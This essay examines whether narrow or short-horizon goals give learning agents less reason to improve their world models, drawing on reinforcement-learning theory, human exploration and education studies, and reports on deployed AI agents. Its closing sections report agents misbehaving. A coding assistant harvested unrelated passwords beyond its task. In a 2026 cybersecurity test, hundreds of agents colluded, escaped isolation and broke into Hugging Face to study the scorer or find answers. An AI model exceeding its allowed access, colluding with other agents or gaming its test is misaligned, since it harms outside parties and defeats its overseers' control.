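Some agents learn a model of their environment and use it to plan. Such a model can contain errors that make no difference to the agent's goal. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe exactly which errors these are. Suppose a function $v$ gives the value of being in each state. To evaluate an action $a$ in state $s$, the planner calculates

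$$r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

where $r$ is the expected immediate reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $p$ gives the probability of each next state. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions $v$ if they give the same result in every state, averaged over the actions that each policy would take. A planner that uses only those policies and functions can't tell the two models apart.

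Suppose a robot takes the high street to deliver a parcel. The doorstep may be dry or wet, or the robot may have to turn back. We can compare the true probabilities with those in two faulty models:

| Result | Truth | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered to a dry doorstep | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Delivered to a wet doorstep | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Turned back | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Chance of any delivery | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
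| Chance of a dry delivery | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

If the robot's reward depends only on whether it delivers the parcel, it can plan as well with Model A as with the true probabilities, even though Model A implies that every doorstep is wet. If only dry deliveries count, Model B works as well as the true probabilities and Model A is useless. A robot that must be able to plan for either reward needs the true probabilities.

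Errors can also cancel out. If a wet delivery is worth half as much as a dry one, the high street is worth 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65. A model that predicts a 0.65 chance of a dry delivery, no chance of a wet one and a 0.35 chance of turning back gives the same value, even though all three probabilities are wrong.

A robot whose goal is to deliver as many parcels as possible forever could keep using Model A, because its goal, though open-ended, is narrow enough to make the error harmless. The error would matter if wet doorsteps affected later deliveries, for example because customers with soggy parcels cancelled their orders. A longer goal horizon leaves more time for such indirect effects, so it can make more facts relevant to a narrow goal. At the other extreme, if $\gamma$ is zero, the second term disappears, so the robot needs to know only the expected immediate reward of each action. Its model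 of which state comes next can be completely wrong.

### Adding policies and rewards

If the robot considers only policies that take the high street, its model of a nearby lane can also be completely wrong. But suppose the lane gets parcels through 95% of the time and the model's estimate is 10%. The robot will never choose the lane, so it may never discover the error. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) points out more generally that leaving out even one policy can make the planner miss the best plan, because that policy may be the only optimal one.

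As we add policies and functions, fewer models remain value equivalent to the true one. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, of which 1,900 can vary independently because each set of 20 must add up to 1. Proposition 2 of the 2020 paper implies that five suitably different policies and ten suitably different functions leave at most 1,000 of these numbers free. With the same policies and twenty such functions, only the true model remains. But if the planner considers just one policy, even twenty functions may leave 1,520 numbers free, because they fix only 19 for each of the 20 states.

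An agent with a single reward function doesn't need all of those functions. Under the 2021 paper's definition, the model only has to give the correct long-run value of each policy. Even when this condition covers every possible policy, many models usually meet it, and the best policy in any of them is also the best in the real environment. Features that never affect the reward, such as the background of an image, can behave in any way in the model. Richens and colleagues could recover the complete model from an agent's choices because they varied its goals, but here the goal stays the same.

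### What designers train the model to predict

A narrow goal allows a narrow model, but training doesn't always produce one. Many systems learn their models by predicting everything they observe, whether or not it matters to the goal. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a model trained to reproduce images learns details that are irrelevant to the reward.

 Such a model can therefore be much broader than the agent's goal requires.

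Other methods train the model only on what affects value. Grimm and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2020 on small tasks such as moving between rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole. The value-based models generally led to better policies, especially when the models had little capacity. Grimm and colleagues also argue that MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learns its model in roughly this way. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) notes that for one such method, the models with no error are exactly those that are value equivalent for the learner's current estimate of value. The model therefore has to get different things right as that estimate changes during training.

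It can be hard to know in advance which facts matter. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) describes a model, written as code, that matched its environment to within a billionth in every test. An agent that planned with it still got almost none of the available reward, because the model lacked one rule that the tests never triggered. Giving some errors more weight in training couldn't have fixed this, since the data contained no example of the rule. An agent with a narrow goal may therefore have reason to investigate unfamiliar situations that its plans could lead to, even if its model has been accurate so far.

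### How far ahead to plan with a poor model

An agent's *planning horizon* is how far ahead it looks when it chooses an action. This can be shorter than the agent's goal horizon. For example, a chess player wants to win the game, but may look only three moves ahead.

Looking further ahead can make an agent do worse if its model is poor. Suppose a robot can take a nearby job that is certain to earn 0.6 or choose one of 100 longer routes. Each route is equally likely to earn 1 or 0, but the robot doesn't know this and has tried each route only twice. About 25 routes will have earned 1 both times, so the robot's model values them at 1. If the robot plans far enough ahead to consider them, it will choose one and earn 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 it would earn by considering only the nearby job. After 1,000 trials of each route, it is very unlikely that any would still look better than the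 nearby job, so considering them would do no harm.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) explain this as overfitting, in which a learner mistakes accidents in its data for real patterns, in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They fix the rewards and count how many policies could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. With a discount factor of zero, there is only one, barring ties, because the agent takes the highest immediate reward. The number never falls as the discount factor rises. With 10 states and 2 actions, it eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies, provided the highest reward isn't available in every state. More candidate policies give the agent more chances to pick one that looks good only because of errors in the model.

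Their Theorem 2 limits how much the agent can lose. Let $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ be the discount factor in its actual goal and $\gamma$ the one it plans with. If it has tried every action $n$ times in every state, then with probability at least $1-\eta$ its loss is no more than

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}+\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\eta}}.$$

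Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal. The first term is the loss from ignoring later rewards, and it shrinks to zero as $\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The second term is the loss from model errors. It shrinks with more data but grows quickly with $\gamma$, since the factor $2/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 2 at $\gamma = 0$, 200 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 20,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

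Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 randomly generated environments, always scoring the agent with a discount factor of 0.99. On average, the best discount factor for planning was well below 0.99, and it rose as the agent received more data. The same relationship held within almost every environment. They also tested a planner that had an accurate model but could run only a limited number of simulations. An intermediate planning depth always worked best, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

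Later work supports the link. *POMRL* (2022) finds that more data lengthens the best planning horizon. An experiment in *HaM-World* (2026) varied only the planning horizon of a fixed learned model. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, performance on three of them was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the system's normal setting. The planner observes the real state again after every step, so it can control a long task without accurate predictions of the distant future.

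### Which way the causation runs

Agents may plan over short horizons because their world models are poor, so finding the two together would not by itself show that short horizons give agents little reason to learn. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the agent's goal stayed the same, and only the quality of its model changed how far ahead it should plan. Such an agent can have a strong reason to improve its model, because a better one would also let it plan further ahead. An agent whose goal itself ends soon would not get this extra benefit.

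The planning horizon can also affect what an agent learns. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an ordinary planner with an agent whose objective includes a bonus for reducing uncertainty. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two behaved identically on a diagnosis task and a bandit task, making about six observations on the first and two on the second. Discounting had made the benefit of a long series of observations too small to affect their choices. At 0.99, the agent with the bonus had a higher success rate than the ordinary planner, by 7 percentage points on the diagnosis task and 22 on the bandit task. On a simpler task with only one kind of observation, both agents succeeded at least 99% of the time at every discount factor.

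Together, these effects could keep an agent ignorant even if its goal extends far into the future and better knowledge would help it. A poor model makes a short planning horizon best for now, and an agent that plans only a short way ahead may not see the benefit of the observations that would improve its model.

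## Experiments on people and on trained agents

Testing whether a short horizon reduces learning requires changing how long knowledge will be useful while keeping everything else the same. *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014) did this with people, using a game called the Horizon Task.

### One choice left or six

The player tries to win as many points as possible from two slot machines. Each machine's payouts vary around an average that stays the same throughout a game. According to *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, the standard deviation of the payouts is 8 points, so the player learns little about a machine's average from a single play. A game lasts five or ten plays. The experimenters choose the machine for the first four plays, and the player chooses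 for the remaining one or six. The averages can change with each new game, so what the player learned about the old ones is no longer useful.

With one choice left, the player should pick the machine that looks better, because no later choice could benefit from new information. With six choices left, the player may have reason to try the less familiar machine. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* points out that comparing short and long games also controls for people's different attitudes to the unfamiliar. Someone who just likes unfamiliar machines will pick them in short games too, so this preference won't show up as a difference between short and long games.

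The experimenters dictate the first four plays because people who choose freely play the better-paying machine more often, and so end up knowing more about it. The experimenters then can't easily tell whether people avoid the other machine because it is unfamiliar or because it has paid badly. In the Horizon Task, the player sees either one play of one machine and three of the other, or two plays of each. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration* defines *directed exploration* as the increase, from short games to long ones, in how often people choose the machine they have seen only once. *Random exploration* is the same kind of increase, but in how often they choose the machine that has paid less so far, after seeing two plays of each has made the machines equally familiar.

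We can roughly calculate what a good player should do. Suppose a player starts with no idea of either machine's average, and the two look equally good after one play of the first and three of the second. One more play would typically change the player's estimate by about 5.7 points for the first machine, but only 2.3 for the second. If the player then sticks with whichever machine looks better, the information from that play adds about 11 points over the remaining five choices if it was on the first machine, and about 5 if it was on the second. This player should try the less familiar machine even if it looks up to about 4 points worse. In a short game, the new information adds nothing.

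### How much people's choices change

Wilson and colleagues concluded that people explore by controlling both how much they seek information and how variable their choices are. But the number of choices left can have only a small effect on information-seeking. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, a 2020 replication with 82 people, found that players chose the less familiar machine 51.5% of the time with one choice left and 54.9% with six. This difference of 3.4 percentage points had a standardised effect size of 0.24, which psychologists usually consider small. Its p-value was 0.084, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time.

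Even an ideal player wouldn't always choose the less familiar machine in a long game, because sometimes the other machine looks much better. The replication also found that directed exploration, but not random exploration, was correlated with how people discount later rewards. This fits the idea that directed exploration depends on how much someone values later choices.

A larger study gives stronger evidence that the average effect is real. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* (Witte, Thalmann and Schulz, 2025) tested 236 people and retested 175 of them six weeks later. In both sessions, people sought more information when they had more chances to use it. The study measured directed exploration as a parameter in a statistical model fitted to the players' choices, not as a percentage. The parameter was 0.81 (95% interval 0.48 to 1.14) in the first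 session and 1.18 (95% interval 0.76 to 1.59) in the second.

Players' willingness to choose a worse-looking machine was less consistent. It was greater in long games in the first session, but the difference disappeared in the second. *Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity* used a different task with long and short horizons. In a pilot study of 61 people, participants chose lower-value options more often when the horizon was long, with an effect size of about 0.46. But a lower-value option isn't always more informative, so this result doesn't directly measure how much people wanted to learn.

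Brain stimulation suggests that directed and random exploration depend on partly different processes. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration* reports that stimulating an area at the front of the brain with magnetic pulses affected directed but not random exploration.

### When the same people explore less

The Horizon Task is much less informative about individuals than about the average person. Witte and colleagues compared people's directed exploration across two sessions and found a consistency of 0.30, where 1 is perfect. They regard this as poor. The score is low partly because the measure is a difference between two conditions, so it combines the errors in both.

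People's directed exploration in the Horizon Task also correlated only weakly with their exploration in two other bandit tasks (0.12 and 0.17). In one of these tasks, players made 200 choices among four options whose average payouts kept changing. They had many more choices ahead of them than in the Horizon Task, yet on average they avoided the options they were uncertain about. The changing payouts made information go out of date, which gave players less reason to explore, but that alone doesn't explain why they avoided those options. A long horizon may therefore increase exploration in one task without making people explore much in another.

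After simplifying their models, Witte and colleagues identified tendencies to explore that were common to all three tasks. These tendencies correlated highly with working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time. They did not correlate significantly with how much people said they liked to explore. So in these games, seeking information may reflect skill at the task more than curiosity.

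A long game has only five more choices than a short one, and those choices take very little time. This supports the earlier bandit calculation, in which the value of exploring depends on how often the agent can use what it learns. The Horizon Task doesn't test whether people learn less when their goals are narrow or have a ceiling, because the goal in every game is to win as many points as possible.

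### Expected lifespan and education

People can benefit from education for the rest of their lives, so it is worth more to them if they expect to live longer. This is difficult to test by comparing healthy and unhealthy populations, because illness also keeps children out of school. Two studies try to separate the effect of expecting a longer life from the effect of better health.

One study concerns Huntington's disease, an inherited disorder of the nervous system that shortens life. Someone with one affected parent has about a 50% chance of carrying the mutation that causes it. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, compared people who started with the same risk but turned out to differ in whether they had the disease. Those with the mutation completed less education and job training. The elasticity of college attendance with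 respect to life expectancy was about 1.0, so a 10% shorter life expectancy went with about 10% less college attendance. A working-paper version gave a lower elasticity, 0.40, for completing college.

Inheriting the mutation is a matter of chance, so the two groups should have similar family backgrounds on average. People also can't do much to change their risk, so their education is unlikely to affect who becomes ill. But Huntington's disease can affect thinking, and if it begins early it may make studying harder or less rewarding. Someone with the mutation may also expect to be less able to use their education in the years before they die. Some of the difference in education could therefore come from the disease itself rather than from having fewer years ahead.

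The other study avoids much of this problem by looking at a danger that affected girls only after they had left school. In *Life Expectancy and Human Capital Investments* (2009), Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney studied a sudden fall in deaths in childbirth in Sri Lanka. In 1946, there were 1.8 maternal deaths per 100 live births, and women had about five children, so a woman's lifetime risk of dying in childbirth was about 9%. The government then expanded free maternity care, hospitals, midwifery and ambulance services, and doctors began using new drugs such as penicillin. By 1953, the rate had fallen to 0.5 per 100 live births.

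This added about 1.5 years, or 4.1%, to the years a 15-year-old girl could expect to live before age 65. It had no comparable direct effect on boys. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney therefore measured whether girls' education rose more than boys' in the districts where maternal deaths fell most. Comparing girls with boys in the same district helps rule out changes that affected both, such as a new school.

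They estimated these effects of the whole fall in maternal deaths:

| Outcome for girls | Estimated increase | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Literacy, ages 5–19 | 1.1 percentage points | p-value of 0.06 |
| Share in school, ages 5–24 | 1.2 percentage points | Not significant after adjusting for other diseases |
| Years of schooling, from the 1971 census | 0.17 years | Depends on a correction for missing data |

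Girls' literacy had been 44% in 1946, so the relative increase was about 2.5%, compared with about 4% for schooling. For each extra year of life expectancy, girls received about 0.11 more years of schooling. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney compare this estimate with an earlier theoretical calculation, which suggested 0.66 years, and an earlier comparison between countries, which found no effect.

### How secure the Sri Lankan result is

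Women aged 25 to 44 in 1953 had already finished their education when maternal deaths fell. If the effect on girls came from their longer life expectancy, these women's literacy should not have changed in the same way. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney found no significant effect on the women's literacy, and the estimate was much closer to zero than the one for girls.

They also considered whether girls were learning more because their mothers were less likely to die. A girl who loses her mother may leave school to take over her work at home. But the share of children without mothers fell by only about 1.2 percentage points. Even if every girl without a mother had remained illiterate, and no boy's literacy had suffered, the fall would have raised girls' literacy by only 0.5 percentage points, less than half the estimated increase.

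Better health care might also have helped girls' education more than boys'. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney tested this with malaria and other diseases that affected both sexes, and found no strong evidence that girls' literacy responded more to these diseases than boys' did. When they adjusted their main estimate for several of them, the effect of maternal deaths on literacy became larger. Changes in national education policy, such as abolishing school fees, could bias the result only if they helped girls more than boys in the districts where maternal deaths fell most.

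The statistical evidence is weaker than these checks might suggest, because the study has only nineteen districts. The standard error of the main literacy estimate is about half the estimate. When Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney recalculated the standard error by leaving out one district at a time, it rose to about four-fifths of the estimate. Leaving out the two districts with unusually high maternal mortality hardly changed the estimated effect, but made it too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

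The result for years of schooling has a different problem, which is that the 1971 census was missing schooling information more often for some groups than for others. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney found no effect before correcting for this. After correcting for it, they found an increase of 0.17 years, but the correction requires strong assumptions about the people whose information is missing. A method with fewer assumptions gave a range too wide to be useful. The increase in the share of children attending school implies a similar gain of 0.23 years, which makes the corrected result more believable.

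The study also assumes that families noticed the change and expected it to last, although there are no records of how long parents thought their daughters would live. Families did have slightly more children as childbirth became safer, which suggests that they noticed. This evidence is also tentative, because other causes are harder to exclude without a comparison between girls and boys.

### Why a longer life had a modest effect

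Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney calculate that the fall in maternal deaths was equivalent to reducing a woman's yearly risk of death from 1.10% to 0.93% throughout her working life. For someone deciding whether to invest in education, this should have the same effect as lowering their discount rate by 0.17 percentage points.

Such a fall in the risk of death matters more to a patient person than to an impatient one. Suppose education brings the same benefit every year until death, with no retirement. The fall in risk makes this benefit about 18% more valuable to someone who discounts the future only because they might die, but only about 3% more valuable to someone who also discounts each year by 5% for other reasons. A longer life should therefore have little effect on an agent that gives distant years little weight.

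Education is also an imperfect measure of how much people want to understand the world. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney note that education can help a woman marry well, give her more say in her household and improve her children's health. Some of these benefits may come from having attended school rather than from what she learned there. Parents usually decide whether a girl goes to school, and they may care about her future for their own reasons. Literacy is closer to general knowledge, since it helps a person learn about many things.

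The people in both studies had many goals, most of them unbounded. The studies suggest that people invest less in broadly useful knowledge when they have less time to use it. But they don't show that someone with only a few years to live stops learning about urgent problems. A person with Huntington's disease might skip college and still learn a great deal about the disease.

### Agents that learned from more data

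Experimenters have much tighter control over artificial agents than over people, because they can choose the agents' goals, experience and surroundings. Richens and colleagues ran a simulation to accompany their proof that an agent competent at deep goals must have an accurate world model. They created a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action in each state had at most 5 possible results.

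Richens and colleagues trained ten agents on each of eleven amounts of data, ranging from 500 to 10,000 steps. Each agent learned a model of the environment from its own record of random actions. When it was given a goal, it worked out the best plan according to that model.

They then tried to recover each agent's model from its choices alone, using a simplified version of the method in the proof. They asked the agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures, much like the bets in Cifuentes's later version. Longer runs allow more precise estimates but make the goals deeper.

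The average errors in the recovered probabilities included these:

| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of data | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.073 | 0.031 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

The agents in each column have had the same amount of experience, and only the questions put to them change. Deeper goals reveal an agent's beliefs more precisely but can't correct them, so with 500 steps of data the average error stays at about 0.155 however deep the goals become. An agent with this little data has tried each action in each state only about five times on average.

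Across each row, the questions stay the same and the agents have more data. At depth 600, four times as much data halves the error, and twenty times as much reduces it to a fifth. We would expect roughly this, since the error in an estimated probability usually shrinks with the square root of the number of trials.

Richens and colleagues also report that the error falls roughly with the square root of goal depth, measured as the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate was no more than 4%. Agents with more data had better models, so they could handle deeper goals. The experiment didn't test whether giving agents deeper goals during training would improve their models, so the relationship between depth and accuracy doesn't show that ambitious goals lead to more knowledge. As with the planning horizons that Jiang and colleagues studied, better knowledge came first and made longer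 plans worthwhile.

The experiment also can't show whether agents with deep goals develop a world model on their own, because every agent had one by design. It can't show whether they would seek information either, because all their data came from random actions.

The simulation by Richens and colleagues shows that the recovery method can work even when an agent breaks the theorem's assumptions. The theorem limits how badly an agent may do on any goal, but every group of agents in the simulation failed almost completely on some goals. Suppose a robot has crossed a bridge on all five of its attempts and concludes that it always will. It would then bet on 200 successful crossings in a row rather than on the next crossing failing. If its true chance of crossing is 0.9, the first bet is almost certain to lose, while the second would win 10% of the time. Richens and colleagues could still recover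 fairly accurate models of the environment from agents that made such mistakes, as long as the agents performed well on average on deep goals.

### Changing the goals and keeping the data fixed

An experimenter could test whether an agent's goals affect what it learns by training networks with no built-in world model on the same experience. Some networks would learn to choose actions for goals about the next step, and others for goals with many steps. Within each group, some would have a single kind of goal and others a wide variety. This would separate the effect of the goals' depth (how many steps they take) from that of their breadth (how varied they are).

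The networks would also need equally useful feedback. An agent with difficult goals may rarely succeed, so it gets few rewards to learn from. An agent with a capped reward may get no further feedback once it reaches the cap. If either agent ended up with a poor world model, the cause might be a lack of feedback rather than a lack of reason to learn. In a simulated environment, the experimenter could avoid this problem by calculating the best action for every goal and training each network to choose it.

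Measuring what the networks have learned would be harder. Richens and colleagues queried agents about long runs of successes, and a network trained only on next-step goals would not have been trained to respond to such queries. The experimenter could train a *probe*, a simple program that tries to predict the environment's behaviour from the network's internal activity. Richens and colleagues warn that the knowledge a probe finds may be partly in the probe itself. A fair test would therefore also train the same kind of probe on an untrained network and measure how much better the probes predict from the trained ones.

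This would show what training gives an agent, but not whether the agent has reason to seek more. For that, the agent must be able to give something up in return for information. The earlier tunnel example would make a simple test, with a usual route that earns 0.6 a turn and an untried tunnel that probably earns nothing but may earn 1. Whether the agent should try the tunnel depends on its goal:

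| Turns left | What the agent wants | Should it try the tunnel? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | As many points as possible | No |
| 10 | As many points as possible | Yes |
| 10 | Up to 6 points, with no benefit from more | No |
| 10 | At least 8 points, with no benefit from fewer or more | Yes |
| 3 | At least 2.5 points, with no benefit from fewer or more | Yes |

An agent that has ten turns and wants no more than 6 points is certain to get them by the usual route, but would fall short if it tried the tunnel and found it blocked. If it needs 8 points, it can't get them by the usual route, so the tunnel is its only chance. The tunnel is also the only chance for an agent that needs 2.5 points in three turns, even though its goal is narrow, bounded and short-horizon.

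The agent would have to receive its goal as an instruction, so that the experimenter could change the goal without retraining the agent. Its training should leave out some combinations of goals and deadlines. An agent that had merely learned to try unfamiliar routes would try the tunnel in all five cases, whereas one that responded to the value of information would try it in only three.

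## Observation of AI systems deployed on limited tasks

The tunnel test suits an agent that starts out ignorant and learns only what its goal makes worthwhile. Today's AI systems do much of their learning before they receive a limited goal. Developers first train a large language model to predict text of every kind (*pre-training*), then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. A customer then gives it a limited job, such as sorting complaints about late parcels.

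As Zhu notes, a system that predicts text well may acquire an implicit representation of the world that the text describes. The model therefore has some knowledge of roads, weather and angry customers before it is given a job. The job is more text for the model to read, and reading it doesn't change the model's *weights*, the numbers in the network that training adjusted. So a model that is sorting complaints still contains what it learned about chemistry and Roman law, unlike the sea squirt larva, which breaks down machinery it no longer needs.

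We can't infer from a system's broad knowledge that its task gave it any reason to acquire that knowledge. That knowledge also changes what the system has left to learn. A model that already understands how email works gains little by studying email, but it can't have learned from pre-training what is in a particular customer's inbox or how an examiner will mark a particular test. When such an agent looks for information, it will mostly look for local facts like these.

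An agent with a limited task may also collect far more information than it needs. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* relays a case from the security company NordLayer. An engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The assistant needed one access token from a settings file, but it read the whole file, including passwords for unrelated systems, in ten sessions over three weeks. When the file was missing from a fresh copy of the project, it retrieved all the settings stored on the computer. It probably had no use for most of what it collected. Reading a whole file takes an agent hardly more effort than reading one line, so even a tiny chance that the rest will help can be reason enough to read it, unless the agent gives weight to the harm of exposing passwords.

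### Who gains from a better general model

Even if a limited task gives an agent little reason to improve its world model, the company that sells the agent may have a strong reason to improve it. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a single model for filling in forms, updating customer records, organising calendars, analysing scientific data, testing software and finding an apartment. Any improvement in what the model knows about the world can help with all of these tasks.

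Suppose an improvement costs $10 million to develop and makes each job one cent more valuable to the customer. No single job would justify the expense, but if the model does five billion jobs, the improvement is worth $50 million to customers, and the developer can charge for part of that. The developer is in the same position as the company with ten thousand delivery robots, which buys a survey that would not be worth buying for one robot. The incentive to improve accuracy comes from the number of customers, and would exist even if every agent cared only about finishing its current job.

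Some users seem to value general ability highly. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) describes a survey in which OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their access to the most advanced coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. The respondents work for the company that makes the agents, and they didn't have to give anything up.

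The incentive has limits. A company with one very common task may prefer a small specialised model that is cheaper to run, and customers can reward only the accuracy they notice. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. If developers train and select models on such grades, the models may learn more about graders than about the things customers care about.

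### What the task-horizon figures measure

Developers are also selling models that can do longer tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures this by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fitting a curve that predicts an AI system's chance of success from the time a person needs. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put this horizon at about 110 minutes for the best models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

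By early 2026, the figures were much higher and much less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second figure has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test has few very long tasks, METR often had to guess how long people would take on them, and the best models now complete nearly everything in the test.

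In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, estimating its time horizon at 16 hours or more. The page now carries a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

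METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They are self-contained, a computer can mark them, and the people METR times lack the background knowledge that an experienced employee would have. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that choosing tasks a computer can mark favours clearly defined work, and that horizons on real research are far shorter. OpenAI's figures, which *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* also reports, support this. Its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. So the longest research tasks that the agents complete half the time would take a person a few hours at most. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved.

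These numbers measure how difficult a task is, not which outcomes the agent cares about, so none of them is a goal horizon. METR points out that its measure also isn't the length of time an agent can work on its own, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's measure of task length also doesn't track how much reason an agent has to learn. METR counts solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems in a row as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. But an agent that cared about all 1,000 answers could use a better method 1,000 times, so it might have more reason to look for one than an agent with a single 12-hour task. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Success at such tasks requires learning during the task. Longer task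 horizons are therefore evidence that agents are getting better at learning within a task, but they don't show whether agents care about anything after it.

### A bounded test that led to a break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to retrieve one answer from one piece of software by using one specified flaw. The goal was narrow, the agent could only pass or fail, and its run ended when it submitted an answer or used up its budget. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, knowing that this was outside their task. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR employees and a researcher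 from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out at OpenAI's offices.

Many of the tasks were impossible to do in the intended way. The agents had found a way to work out the answers without doing the tasks, but they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got them. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be motivated mainly by a wish to understand how the scorer worked. It had an AI system read the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and label their reasons, often giving one agent several. Here are six of its seven categories, next to a rough judgement of whether each reason had to do with the agent's own test:

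| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 | Could it help the agent pass its own test? |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 | Yes, if the agent was right about the scorer |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 | Yes |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 | Only indirectly |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 | Only by luck |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 | Not in itself |
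| Helping other agents | 21 | No |

When the AI system doing the labelling, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. METR says that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it had no time to check the labels in detail. Other copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that the system gave a misleading account.

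Other accounts put more weight on the search for solutions. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day as METR's report, calls looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident, though it also describes how much the agents reasoned about the scorer. An agent's written reasoning is better evidence of its motives than its actions alone, but people who studied this incident closely still described the agents' motives differently.

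### Was the knowledge beyond the task?

OpenAI asked the agents to exploit a program, which doesn't require knowing how a scorer works. But many agents reasoned as if their goal was to pass the test. An agent that thinks it has almost no chance of passing has a lot to gain from information that would let it pass, even though its goal is bounded.

The agents misjudged how close they were to passing. OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the answer, and most of the agents already had the right one. They could have passed by submitting it, so the days of extra work gained them nothing. Their mistake was the opposite of overconfidence, which makes an agent stop learning too early. They also had no safe way to check whether they would pass, because submitting an answer ended the run. Since they thought they would fail, they had a much stronger reason to continue than Bostrom's paperclip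 agent.

ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the incident. OpenAI reports that those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Each was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. All of these goals were equally narrow and had the same upper limit, but they differed in how hard that limit was to reach. Part of the gap may have a simpler cause, because agents that finish quickly have less time to come across other agents. Even so, this is the best evidence in the case that an agent with a bounded goal searches more widely when it is likely to fail.

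Some of the agents' behaviour is hard to explain by their own tests. Several ran experiments whose results would reach other agents only after their own runs had ended. An agent that cared only about its current episode would have no reason to do this. METR describes one agent that put its own task first. It gave up the idea of a risky experiment after estimating that it had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of ruining its task. Another agent had a large budget left but agreed to end its run for the sake of the others. It thought its own prospects were already close to zero because the scorer would reject its answer whatever it did.

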